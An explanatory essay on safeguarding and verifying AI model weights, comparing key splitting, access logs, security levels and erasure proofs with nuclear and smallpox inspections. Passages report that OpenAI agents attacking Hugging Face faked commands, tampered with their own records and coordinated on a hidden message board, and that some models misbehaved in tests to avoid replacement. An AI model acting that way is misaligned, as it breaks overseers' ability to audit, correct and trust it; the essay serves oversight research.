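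An inspector testing for dangerous capabilities needs an exemption from filters on the model's answers, since they would hide what she came to find. The facility could let her see everything on her screen and filter only the files she wanted to take away. This filter would often raise false alarms, because a report on dangerous answers looks a lot like a dangerous answer, so a person with the right expertise would have to decide the doubtful cases. The usual solution would be to export the finding without the dangerous instructions. For example, she could report that the model gave complete and correct instructions in 14 of 20 attempts, and leave the instructions inside the facility for another authorised inspector to check.

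An inspector often doesn't need to read the hazardous answers. A program can grade them inside the facility and give her the scores, or a trusted language model could read them for her, as *Auditor in a box* suggests. She may then miss an odd detail that would have led her to something important, so a few people should still read a sample.

For those people, the controls have to depend on who they are and what they have agreed to. Hurel and colleagues recommend need-to-know access, which the custodian could apply by dividing a hazardous test so that no inspector sees every step. The custodian could also choose inspectors who already know the field so well that they would learn little from the answers. A government scientist who already works on defences against biological weapons is a safer choice than a talented generalist, even if both sign the same agreement. For software flaws, the facility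 can also wait to release the details until the people responsible for the software have fixed it and users have had time to update.

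## Custody: storage, keys, transport and disposal

An inspection lasts a few weeks, but the custodian has to look after the files for years. It needs to know which copies exist, who can open them and when to dispose of them. Museums and police evidence rooms keep similar records for physical objects, but files are harder to track because someone can copy them without removing the original.

### From registration to disposal

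Suppose the developer of the 2 TB example model saves a checkpoint that could help someone build a weapon. A staff member enters the file in a register, with its size, hash, the machine that holds it and the person responsible for it. The compressed version and any fine-tuned variants each get their own entry that names the file they came from. Backups need entries too, because a thief will target whichever copy has the weakest protection.

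The register should be confidential, since a list of locations would help a thief. But the developer can safely give the hashes to an outside body, because nobody can work out the weights from them. If the developer later shows an inspector a different file, its hash won't match the one the outside body holds.

The developer then encrypts the checkpoint and keeps the key on a separate system run by different people, so neither the storage administrators nor the key holders can read the checkpoint on their own. If the register also includes a hash of the encrypted file, staff can check that the file is intact without decrypting it.

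One person requests access to the file and gives a reason, and a second person approves the request, as under Anthropic's rules for its weights. The second person shouldn't work for the first, or the approval will be a weak safeguard. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of letting in outsiders, including stolen login details and "access persistence", or access that outlasts its purpose. They recommend time-bound access, so an inspector's account should expire automatically on the last day of her visit.

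An access log records every request, approval and opening. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. An administrator could still do that, but the change would be detected if the custodian sent the latest hash to an outside body every day.

The log also has to be out of the model's reach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records during the July attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked commands, all of them small experiments. The agents coordinated on a message board they set up inside OpenAI's software store. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a week after the last significant attack, and by then agents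 had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the store. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. Continuously copying the records to separate storage would have left much less doubt.

If the checkpoint has to be moved, the sender encrypts it with a new key used only for that journey. The recipient checks the hash on arrival, and the sender then releases the key through a separate channel.

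When the recipient no longer needs the file, they have to return the drive and delete any copies on other machines. The quickest way to destroy an encrypted file is to destroy its key, which also makes any forgotten backups useless. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the file, and proving that to an outsider is much harder than destroying the key.

### Splitting a key among five people

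If only one person has the key, the file is lost if she dies and at risk if she is dishonest. Giving copies to five people prevents the loss but increases the risk of dishonesty. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that addresses both problems. It can split a key into five shares so that any three of them recover it and any two reveal nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that many parabolas pass through any two points, but three points determine only one. Suppose the key is 42, and all numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, as hours on a clock do, so that 100 becomes 3. A computer picks two random numbers, here 15 and 7, and uses them to write a formula:

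f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x²

It gives each holder the value of f for his or her own number and then deletes the formula and the key.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 3 | 53 | 20 | 1 |

The key is f(0). If holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, they can calculate it as 3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236, which becomes 42 after subtracting 97 twice. Holders 2, 3 and 5 would use different multipliers and calculate 5 × 3 − 5 × 53 + 1 = −249, which becomes 42 after adding 97 three times. The multipliers depend only on which holders meet, so they don't need to be secret.

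Holders 1 and 2 can't work out the key by themselves. They know only that it is 183 plus holder 3's share, which could be any of the 97 numbers, and each would give a different key. A real system works the same way with numbers about 32 bytes long.

The remaining holders can still open the file if one or two are absent, but if three lose their shares, nobody can ever open it. A holder who refuses to cooperate has the same effect as an absent one.

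A holder who lies can do more damage. Suppose holder 3 submits 54 instead of 53. The group calculates 43, the file doesn't open, and nobody else knows who lied. But if holder 3 sees the result, he can correct for his lie and be the only one with the real key. To prevent this, the computer that creates the shares can publish a hash of each one, so the group can check the shares before combining them. The group could also collect all five shares and identify the false one, because the other four would fit the same parabola. With only four shares, they could tell that somebody had lied but not who.

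If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three of the five are available is about 0.9%. If each has a 5% chance of being open to bribery, the chance that a thief could bribe at least three is about 0.1%. These figures assume that the holders' circumstances are independent, which isn't true if all five work for the same company or live under the same government. The holders should therefore come from different organisations and preferably different countries.

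Splitting the key protects the file only while the file is encrypted. Once three holders have combined their shares, the whole key exists on one computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. The holders should therefore combine their shares inside a secure enclave, then encrypt the file again with a new key split into new shares. These measures don't help if the developer keeps an unencrypted copy on another server.

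### Who should hold the file

Every possible custodian could abuse its position, though in different ways:

| Custodian | Main abuse | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Hiding, swapping or destroying an embarrassing file | An outside body holds the hashes, and the developer can't destroy registered files alone |
| A government body | Using the model for its own purposes, or favouring some companies over others | The agency that holds the file may not use it for other work, and publishes its rules for access |
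| An independent trustee | Siding with whoever pays it | Fixed funding, and no power to open the file alone |
| Joint custody | One party blocking access for the others | Any three of five can open the file, with a deadline for answering requests |

The developer is the obvious custodian of any model it still sells, because it has to run the model every day. Storing a second copy elsewhere gives thieves another target and doesn't stop the developer from misusing the first. Registering hashes with an outside party takes little effort and at least makes it harder to swap files unnoticed.

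Governments have more experience of guarding secrets, but they also want to use powerful models and decide who else may use them. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving access "customer by customer". An earlier export order against Anthropic's models had come from the Commerce Department, and companies were confused about who was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepted that a government may recall dangerous models but called the approach to Anthropic "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

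The power in these cases came from controlling access and didn't require holding the weights. A government that also held the weights could deny a model to everyone else and keep using it. Hurel and colleagues don't address this problem because their framework covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators.

An independent trustee has less reason to misuse a model, but it would have to build strong defences from scratch and would probably depend on fees from the companies whose files it guards. It is better suited to holding one share of a key, because a single share is useless by itself.

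For a model that nobody runs any more, joint custody seems best. The developer could hold two of the five key shares, and a government institute, a trustee and a person appointed by a court could hold one each. The developer would need one outsider's agreement to open the file, while the three outsiders could open it without the developer. The developer could still delete the file, so the trustee should also store an encrypted copy. This is a limited form of distribution, but a thief who broke into the trustee's building would get only the encrypted file and one share.

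### RAND's security levels

A custodian also has to decide which thieves to keep out. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop. It also indicates roughly how many people and how much money the largest operation at each level would involve.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the operation |
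|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

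The attacker's budget is a thousand times as large at SL5 as at SL3, and RAND thought a company couldn't reach SL5 without help from the government's security agencies.

Developers have since used the levels mainly to set targets. In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force has been working out what the top level would require in practice.

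Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4, described in the previous section, seem to fall between SL2 and SL3, some way short of what a custodian would need against a determined state. They are meant to stop criminal groups, as SL3 is, but not the sophisticated insiders that SL3 also covers. SL2 also looks low for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, since a group of ten professional criminals is well beyond what it is meant to stop.

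A level describes one protected system, so a developer at SL4 that lends weights to a partner at SL2 has weights protected at SL2.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

OpenAI's transfer of its o3 model to Los Alamos is the best-documented case of a company physically moving valuable weights to a government site. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that its Venado supercomputer would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on the machine.

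The account of the locked briefcases and armed security comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 and dates the delivery to May 2025. The laboratory's August 2025 announcement describes the chips and the planned research but not how the weights arrived. In the spring 2026 issue of its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that OpenAI's models began running on Venado "about a year ago", which fits a delivery in May.

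The date the computer left the open network is less clear. Keating says August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory said on 28 August only that it had happened "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the weights arrived about three months before the machine moved to the classified network, so the network's isolation can't by itself explain why somebody carried them there by hand. The company may not have wanted to send them over the internet.

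Encryption would protect the weights better than armed guards. If the drives in the briefcases were encrypted and the key travelled separately, a gang that overpowered the guards could not have read the weights. If the key was in the briefcase too, the guards were the only protection.

Once weights are on a classified network, their developer can't monitor how people use them, so it has to rely on a contract and on staff with security clearances. OpenAI's agreement with the US military restricts surveillance of Americans and provides for cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". These staff can object to a use of the model, but if the government ignores them, OpenAI can't remotely switch off a copy that runs on the government's computers.

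Such a copy might also be hard to get back. Van der Weij quotes one person at the laboratory who told Keating that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, and that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on it. The move to the secure network then cut off several scientific projects that had been using the machine. An inspector's copy should have a deletion date set before anyone builds their work around it.

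### The model OpenAI locked away

The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model that the company calls highly persistent. It produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set that OpenAI gave the investigators. The investigators couldn't query the model when they arrived at the end of July. OpenAI told them, "Following the incident, we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access," and said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

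OpenAI had good reasons to encrypt the model's weights. Hundreds of copies of the model had just broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI was still finding out how. Encryption stopped anyone from casually restarting the model and, unlike deletion, preserved the weights.

But it also limited what outsiders could find out. The transcripts show what the model did and, to some extent, how it reasoned, but not what it would have done if, for example, the target had been a hospital or it had believed somebody was watching. METR says it agreed not to cover several questions, including whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The best way to find out is to run the same model again in a changed situation, on a machine with no outside connection.

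OpenAI alone decided to lock the model away, and presumably it could unlock or delete it without anyone else's approval. This is the abuse the table lists for developers, though nothing suggests that OpenAI intended to hide anything, and it gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. An investigator could be more confident if OpenAI registered the model's hash with an outside body and gave others enough key shares that it couldn't destroy the evidence alone. The holders of those shares could then approve a short test in an isolated facility once the immediate danger had passed.

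### Keeping or destroying old models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Its reasons included that some users are attached to old models, that researchers can learn by comparing them with new ones, and that some models had misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also takes seriously the possibility that models have interests of their own.

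Investigators would also benefit from the policy, though none of these reasons is about evidence. If somebody discovers in 2030 that a model released in 2026 had a hidden flaw, Anthropic should still have the file. For investigators, the commitment has two gaps. It might not cover a model that the company only tests, and such a model can cause a serious incident, as OpenAI's did. It also ends if Anthropic goes out of business, when nobody may be left to guard the files or answer questions about them. A trustee with an encrypted copy would help with the second gap.

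The main argument for destruction is that thieves can't steal a file that no longer exists. The risk of theft also accumulates over time, so a 1% chance each year would come to about 18% over 20 years. Storage costs are negligible, but guarding a drive well for that long is expensive.

The harm a theft could cause depends on the model's abilities. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as engineers fix those flaws and newer models overtake it, but one that can help someone make a biological weapon may be as dangerous in 20 years as it is today. The custodian should therefore set a review date for each file rather than assume that old models are harmless.

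The decision to delete a file should also depend on whether anyone could recreate it. If an inspector fine-tunes a temporary copy to remove its refusals, the custodian can delete the result and keep the original, the inspector's training examples and a record of the settings. Someone could use these to produce a very similar, though perhaps not identical, model later. Nobody can recreate the original weights of a model involved in an incident, or the logs of what it did, so the custodian should keep those at least until every investigation and court case has ended.

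A split key also helps with disposal. If recovering the key takes three of five shares, any three holders can make the file permanently unreadable by destroying theirs, because the remaining two aren't enough. A developer with two shares could neither open the file nor destroy the key without an outsider's agreement.

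## Verification: digital files compared with physical stocks

A custodian can keep a careful register of its files and still leave one out. Outsiders checking the register of model weights can use many of the methods of inspectors who have monitored plutonium and smallpox virus for decades. However, the most basic method, checking whether any of the stock is missing, does not work for model weights.

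### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries don't take nuclear material from civilian plants to make weapons. Its inspectors start with a calculation that resembles a shop's stocktake. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula, which in plain words is:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

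Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and finishes with 104 kg. It should have 105 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for.

If a plant handles nuclear material as countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, its records and physical stock should match exactly, and any difference needs an investigation. If it handles powders or liquids, inspectors expect a difference because nobody can measure them perfectly. If the typical error is 0.5 kg for each of the opening and closing stocktakes, and 0.1 kg each for the year's receipts and shipments, the combined error is about 0.7 kg. The plant would then show an apparent gain or loss of at least 1 kg about one year in six, even if no material were missing.

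The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The missing 1 kg is an eighth of that, so a thief could reach the full amount by taking 1 kg a year for eight years. Inspectors can catch this by adding up the annual gaps. Each closing stock is also the next year's opening stock, so most of the stocktaking errors cancel out. After eight years the total gap would be 8 kg, far too large to be chance when the error is only about 0.8 kg. The method would still fail if the plant's instruments were always wrong in the same direction.

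Inspectors also need to notice a theft in time. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, and that doing the same with plutonium in used reactor fuel takes one to three months. It uses these estimates to set how quickly it must detect a loss.

The arithmetic is reliable only if the figures are accurate. The IAEA's list of ways to cheat includes falsifying records, replacing stolen fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements and samples, and use seals and surveillance equipment to monitor the material between visits.

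### Smallpox in two laboratories, and in a storage room

Only two laboratories in the world have permission to keep smallpox (variola) virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo, Siberia. According to Domestic Preparedness, a US publication for emergency planners, a 2007 World Health Assembly resolution requires the World Health Organization (WHO) to inspect both every two years.

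WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight inspections of the CDC and seven of VECTOR since 2009. The latest were at VECTOR in November 2025 and at the CDC in April and May 2026. WHO hasn't always kept to the schedule, and the list has no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023.

The inspectors are independent experts from around the world. WHO usually sends them after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for its annual maintenance, so they can enter areas where staff normally handle live virus. According to WHO (2026), the team at the CDC read documents, toured the facility and talked to staff. It assessed the building, staff competence, emergency plans and security, and checked what had changed since the previous visit. It found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with lesser points. After a similar result in 2017, WHO stated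 that the inspection report placed no responsibility on WHO, so the laboratory remains answerable for its own safety.

In 2014, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a laboratory storage room in the US. By then WHO had twice inspected each of the two laboratories authorised to hold the virus, but those inspections couldn't have found vials stored elsewhere. According to NBC News Clone's *Smallpox Vials Discovered in Lab Storage Room, CDC Says*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story, the CDC told WHO about the find and invited it to join the investigation. If the virus was still viable, WHO would be invited to witness its destruction, which is the approved procedure for samples found outside the two authorised laboratories.

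### Why the books always close on a file

If a thief breaks in and copies the 2 TB example model from a developer that holds one registered copy, the plutonium formula shows nothing missing. The developer had one copy at the start of the year, received none, sent none and has one at the end. The result would be the same if the thief made a thousand copies. Better measurement can reveal smaller thefts of plutonium, but it can't help here because copying doesn't reduce the developer's stock.

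Inspectors would also have much less time to detect a theft. A thief with unencrypted weights and suitable chips could start using the model the same day, whereas even someone with plutonium metal needs about a week to make it into a weapon. Annual or monthly checks would therefore come far too late. One stolen copy of a model can also supply everyone who wants it, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is enough for perhaps one bomb.

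Although a custodian can't reconcile its stock of digital files, it can check the traffic leaving an inspection facility against the exports it approved. Suppose its log shows that staff approved 25 MB of exports, while a meter on the outgoing line counted 90 MB. Somebody should then find out what the unaccounted-for 65 MB was. This works because the meter counts copies as they leave, but it can't detect anything that left before it was installed.

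Outsiders may want to know whether a file is the one the developer declared, whether it is the model customers are using, whether somebody has deleted a particular copy, and whether any other copy exists. They need to treat these as separate questions, whereas inspectors can largely settle them together with a plutonium balance.

### Is this the file the developer declared?

This is the easy question. Inspectors of digital files have a better tool for it than nuclear inspectors do, because a hash has no measurement error. A computer that reads 2 GB a second can check all 2 TB in about 17 minutes.

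A matching hash shows only that the file is the same one the developer registered. If the developer registered a weaker model from the start, which is like declaring a dummy fuel assembly, the weaker model's hash will match every time. Running the file can expose this. If the customers' version of the model scores 80% on a difficult test and the registered file scores 40%, the registered file is the wrong one.

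The developer could also register one model correctly and omit another. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness, and a hash helps verify only correctness.

The same limit applies when a file moves between two sites. In an IAEA example, the sender of a drum records its weight as 100 kg and the recipient records 95 kg, which leaves 5 kg to explain. A file whose hash matches on arrival has not changed, but somebody may have copied it on the way.

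### Is it the model in use?

Britain spent ten years on a version of this question. The Chinese company Huawei supplied much of the equipment in British telephone and broadband networks, and the government worried about the risks. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where analysts examined its products. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff (39 at the end of 2019) needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

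The analysts read source code, but telephone networks run binaries, the executable files that a computer builds from that code. To know that she has examined the right software, an analyst has to build the source code herself and get the same binary that the network runs. The centre called this binary equivalence.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and couldn't. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the code and its build systems, and appears to have supplied the full code since 2017. The centre had matched one product by 2018. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, reported that the NCSC had found four other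 products without binary equivalence and that Huawei expected to finish the necessary changes by the middle of 2020.

Without a match, the board could offer only limited assurance. Its reason, quoted by Commsrisk, a website about telecoms risks, was that nobody could trace the code examined in Banbury to the executables that operators were running. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the law firm Skadden, described the board's next report as the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any government up to then.

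By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, which gave it confidence that it had inspected those particular products. But the HCSEC Oversight Board called the matching "a bespoke project" for Britain and doubted that it would last, because Huawei hadn't made it a routine part of producing software. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) gives the same figure and says progress was in line with expectations. By then Huawei had committed to binary equivalence for all officially released network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

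The centre's difficulties don't show that Huawei was cheating. The NCSC blamed "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused those defects. An honest company can fail this test for years because its software process is a mess. A dishonest company can give the same excuse, which makes the test less useful for catching it.

The inspections were still worthwhile. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment that ordinary users could reach, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to limit the risk. Huawei fixed the flaws in Britain, though its fix added a command that switched off other protections. When it is uncertain whether the network runs the inspected code, a flaw in that code is still a good reason to check the network, but finding no flaws is much less reassuring.

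A match also goes out of date. In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of one Huawei 5G base station, which differed enough that the centre had to examine each one. Then US trade sanctions led Huawei to replace American components, so the centre had to start analysing redesigned hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products, because it feared the tightened sanctions would prevent it from providing enough assurance about them.

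### Matching a model to its service

AI inspectors have an advantage over the Banbury analysts because they don't have to build a model from source code. They can test the same weights file that the developer uses to serve customers. But the developer may serve a compressed version with a different hash, or change the model's standing instructions, filters or weights at any time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

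Imamura describes a way to handle the Banbury problem when the inspector can't have the source code. An enclave builds the program and signs a statement that source code with one hash produced a binary with another. The inspector can then link the source code to the binary without seeing either. An enclave could probably also compress the 2 TB example model and sign a statement that the 0.5 TB version came from it.

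The inspector would still need to know that customers' answers come from that file. A developer could serve them from attested hardware, as an earlier section described. In theory, it could also provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing anything else about the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs can add as much as 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than 10 days.

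Their own system, AFTUNE, relies on spot checks. It works for fine-tuning as well as for answering questions, but answers are the simpler case:

1. The developer runs the model normally. Software divides the layers into blocks and records the numbers that pass from one block to the next.
2. The developer immediately sends the customer hashes of these records, so it can't change them later without being caught.
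3. The customer picks some blocks to check, and keeps the choice secret until then.
4. An enclave on the developer's side loads only the weights for those blocks, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

The enclave never has to hold the whole model, so nobody has to spread an enclave over many machines to check a large one.

The chance of detecting a change depends on how much of the model the developer altered. If it faked 5% of the blocks, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If it faked one block in 10,000, the chance would be only 0.6%. Replacing the whole model with a cheaper one should therefore be easy to detect, while a change to a single layer could go unnoticed for a long time.

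Jin and colleagues assume that the developer has published the hash of the original model and that the enclave is secure. An inspector could meet the first assumption by requiring the developer to register the hash of the model she tested. The developer would also have to build the recording into its service. Similarly, at Banbury, outsiders could match the software only after Huawei had changed how it worked.

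### Has somebody deleted a copy?

When an inspection or a partnership ends, the custodian may want proof that a borrowed copy is gone. The machine's owner controls what a list of its files shows, so the list can't prove this. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a better method, a proof of secure erasure, which fills the machine with other data until there is no room left for the old file.

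To check a machine with a 2 TB drive, an inspector uses a secret 32-byte number to generate 2 TB of random-looking data and sends it to the machine. She then sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash of that number followed by all the data. The machine can answer correctly only if it still has all the data, because it can't compress the data or recreate it without her secret. If it had kept the 0.5 TB version of the model, only 1.5 TB of her data would have fitted. She doesn't need to store the 2 TB, because she can generate it again from her secret and compute the same hash. At 1 GB a second, writing the data takes about 33 minutes and reading it back takes another 33.

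A correct answer shows that, at that moment, the drive had no room for anything else. This depends on several conditions:

- **The machine is offline.** Otherwise it could keep the model and store her data on another computer.
- **She fills every kind of memory.** The 30 chips that run the example model have 2.4 TB of working memory between them, enough to hold the entire file while she checks the drives.
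- **She knows the true capacity.** Many solid-state drives have spare space that they don't report, often about 7%. On a 2 TB drive that is 140 GB, too little for the compressed weights but plenty for a small biological model.

The proof also can't show whether the owner copied the model to another drive before the test. Destroying an encryption key or shredding the drive in front of witnesses has the same weakness.

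A proof of erasure is therefore most useful for a machine that outsiders have watched since the model arrived. If the custodian delivered a copy to an isolated machine, sealed the machine and later found the seals intact, a successful erasure would be strong evidence that the copy is gone. The test is much less useful for a developer's own data centre, because it would overwrite everything else stored there, and companies would not agree to that.

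### Does another copy exist?

In the 1990s, nuclear inspectors learned how hard it is to check that a country has declared everything. They had concentrated on declared material, but then discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries that had agreed to put everything under inspection. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access and more information. It now considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

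In 1999 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of one country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Even this conclusion means only that the agency evaluated all the information available to it and found no sign of anything undeclared. The agency acknowledges that it can't provide absolute assurance, and it relies partly on the risk of early detection to deter governments from cheating.

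Its methods work as well as they do because making bomb material takes reactors, enrichment plants and other large facilities that are difficult to hide. A copy of the example model fits on a drive in someone's desk and doesn't have to be connected to anything. It is as easy to overlook as the forgotten smallpox vials, and it doesn't need refrigeration. Searching for such a drive is hopeless unless someone reports it.

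Outsiders could verify more about a model if they had monitored its data centre since the first day of training. If they had counted everything that left, they could say that no complete copy had gone out by any route they measured. It is too late to start this for existing models. The plutonium balance likewise needs a reliable figure for the opening stock.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. No custodian can currently prove that no other copy of a file exists. An agreement could more realistically require a full list of known copies, the right to inspect at short notice, and severe penalties if an unlisted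 copy turns up.

### Seals, cameras and chips

Several physical controls work for files because files are always stored on a physical machine. A seal on a server shows whether anyone has opened it, and sealing its unused sockets makes it harder to plug in a drive. Seals can also save inspectors a lot of work. If a nuclear reactor runs for more than a year without refuelling and its core has stayed sealed since the last check, the IAEA can wait to check the fuel until the operator next opens the reactor. Inspectors could treat a stored checkpoint on a sealed, disconnected machine the same way.

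Cameras can show someone removing a drive or photographing a screen, but not data leaving through a network cable, so they are a good control only where there is no cable or where somebody also meters the traffic. Rules that require two people to be present transfer best from physical stocks to digital files, because one person can object whether the other is trying to steal a vial or a file. Custodians of both have to expect attacks on the controls themselves. Tampering with seals and surveillance comes first on the IAEA's list of ways to conceal a theft.

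The most promising physical control is on the chips that run the models. Nobody can copy a chip, so the formula for plutonium also applies to chips. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, disposes of 500 and counts 11,470 at the end. It should have 11,500, so 30 are missing. Because chips are counted individually, measurement error can't explain the gap. On the assumptions used earlier, 30 chips are exactly enough to run the example model once. The equivalent of a significant quantity would be only eight chips, because a thief could use the compressed version.

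Chip makers sell data-centre chips by the million, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.999% of them to notice that eight were missing. A thief could also legally rent chips from a company that doesn't ask what they are for, or use other kinds of processor that inspectors aren't counting. Hardware controls are therefore unlikely to stop someone from running one stolen copy.

Inspectors are more likely to stop somebody from using a stolen model on a large scale. Running 10,000 copies of the compressed model at once would take 80,000 chips, costing about $2 billion, and a large data centre. Inspectors could find that in much the same way as they find an undeclared nuclear plant. This helps against a thief who wants thousands of AI hackers or a rival research programme, but does little against one who wants the answer to a single dangerous question, and even less if the stolen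 model is a small biological one that runs on an ordinary computer.

### Viruses can be copied too

The contrast between copyable files and countable objects fits plutonium well but smallpox only partly, because a virus replicates. Someone with access to an authorised laboratory could grow more of the virus, take some away and leave the original vial in place, so counting the vials would not reveal the theft.

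People can also store a virus's genetic sequence as a digital file. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters of only four kinds, so it fits into less than 50 KB. The 2 TB example model is about 40 million times as large. Scientists have published the smallpox sequence, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Making smallpox this way would still take rare skills and a laboratory, just as using stolen weights takes chips.

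| | Plutonium | Smallpox virus | Weights of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft always reduce the stock? | Yes | No, a thief can grow more | No |
| How much does a thief need? | About 8 kg for a bomb | One viable sample | One usable copy, 0.5 TB or less |
| Can someone make it without stealing it? | Yes, with a reactor and a separation plant | In principle, from the published sequence | By training a similar model, at great expense |
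| What is easiest to watch? | The material itself | Laboratories and orders for DNA | Outgoing data and large groups of chips |

Governments have already argued about what the sequence means for the remaining stocks. According to Domestic Preparedness, the World Health Assembly recommended in 1996 that the stocks be destroyed in 1999, partly because scientists could use the sequence to answer research questions and diagnose suspected cases without the live virus. The Assembly returned to the issue repeatedly over the next 20 years, and in 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for research. Although the published sequence reduces the need for the stocks, destroying them might not eliminate the virus permanently, because someone might be able to recreate it from the sequence.

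The controls on smallpox have adapted to the risk that someone could rebuild the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all research with the live virus, the sequencing of its genome, and the distribution of its DNA to other researchers under specific rules. Controls on a dangerous model could similarly cover whatever would help someone rebuild it, such as the training data and a detailed record of how the developer trained it, because guarding the weights alone would not prevent rebuilding.

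## Inspections inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026 outsiders began to inspect AI companies on site, much as WHO teams inspect the smallpox laboratories. Researchers call these inspections embedded assessments. The inspectors work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The hardest negotiations have been about which employees the inspectors may talk to and what they may publish, more than about access to the model weights.

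### The terms for testing from outside

Most outside testers still work remotely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its terms for them. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI gives some of them models with fewer safeguards or lets them read a model's raw reasoning. It offers all of them payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. OpenAI must review testers' work for confidentiality and accuracy and approve it before they publish.

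According to the contract excerpts at the end of that post, OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of any model it hasn't released, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using one. If the company never releases a model, a tester's findings about it may stay secret permanently. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It could question the final model and a "railfree" variant through an interface and read the raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire. METR disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

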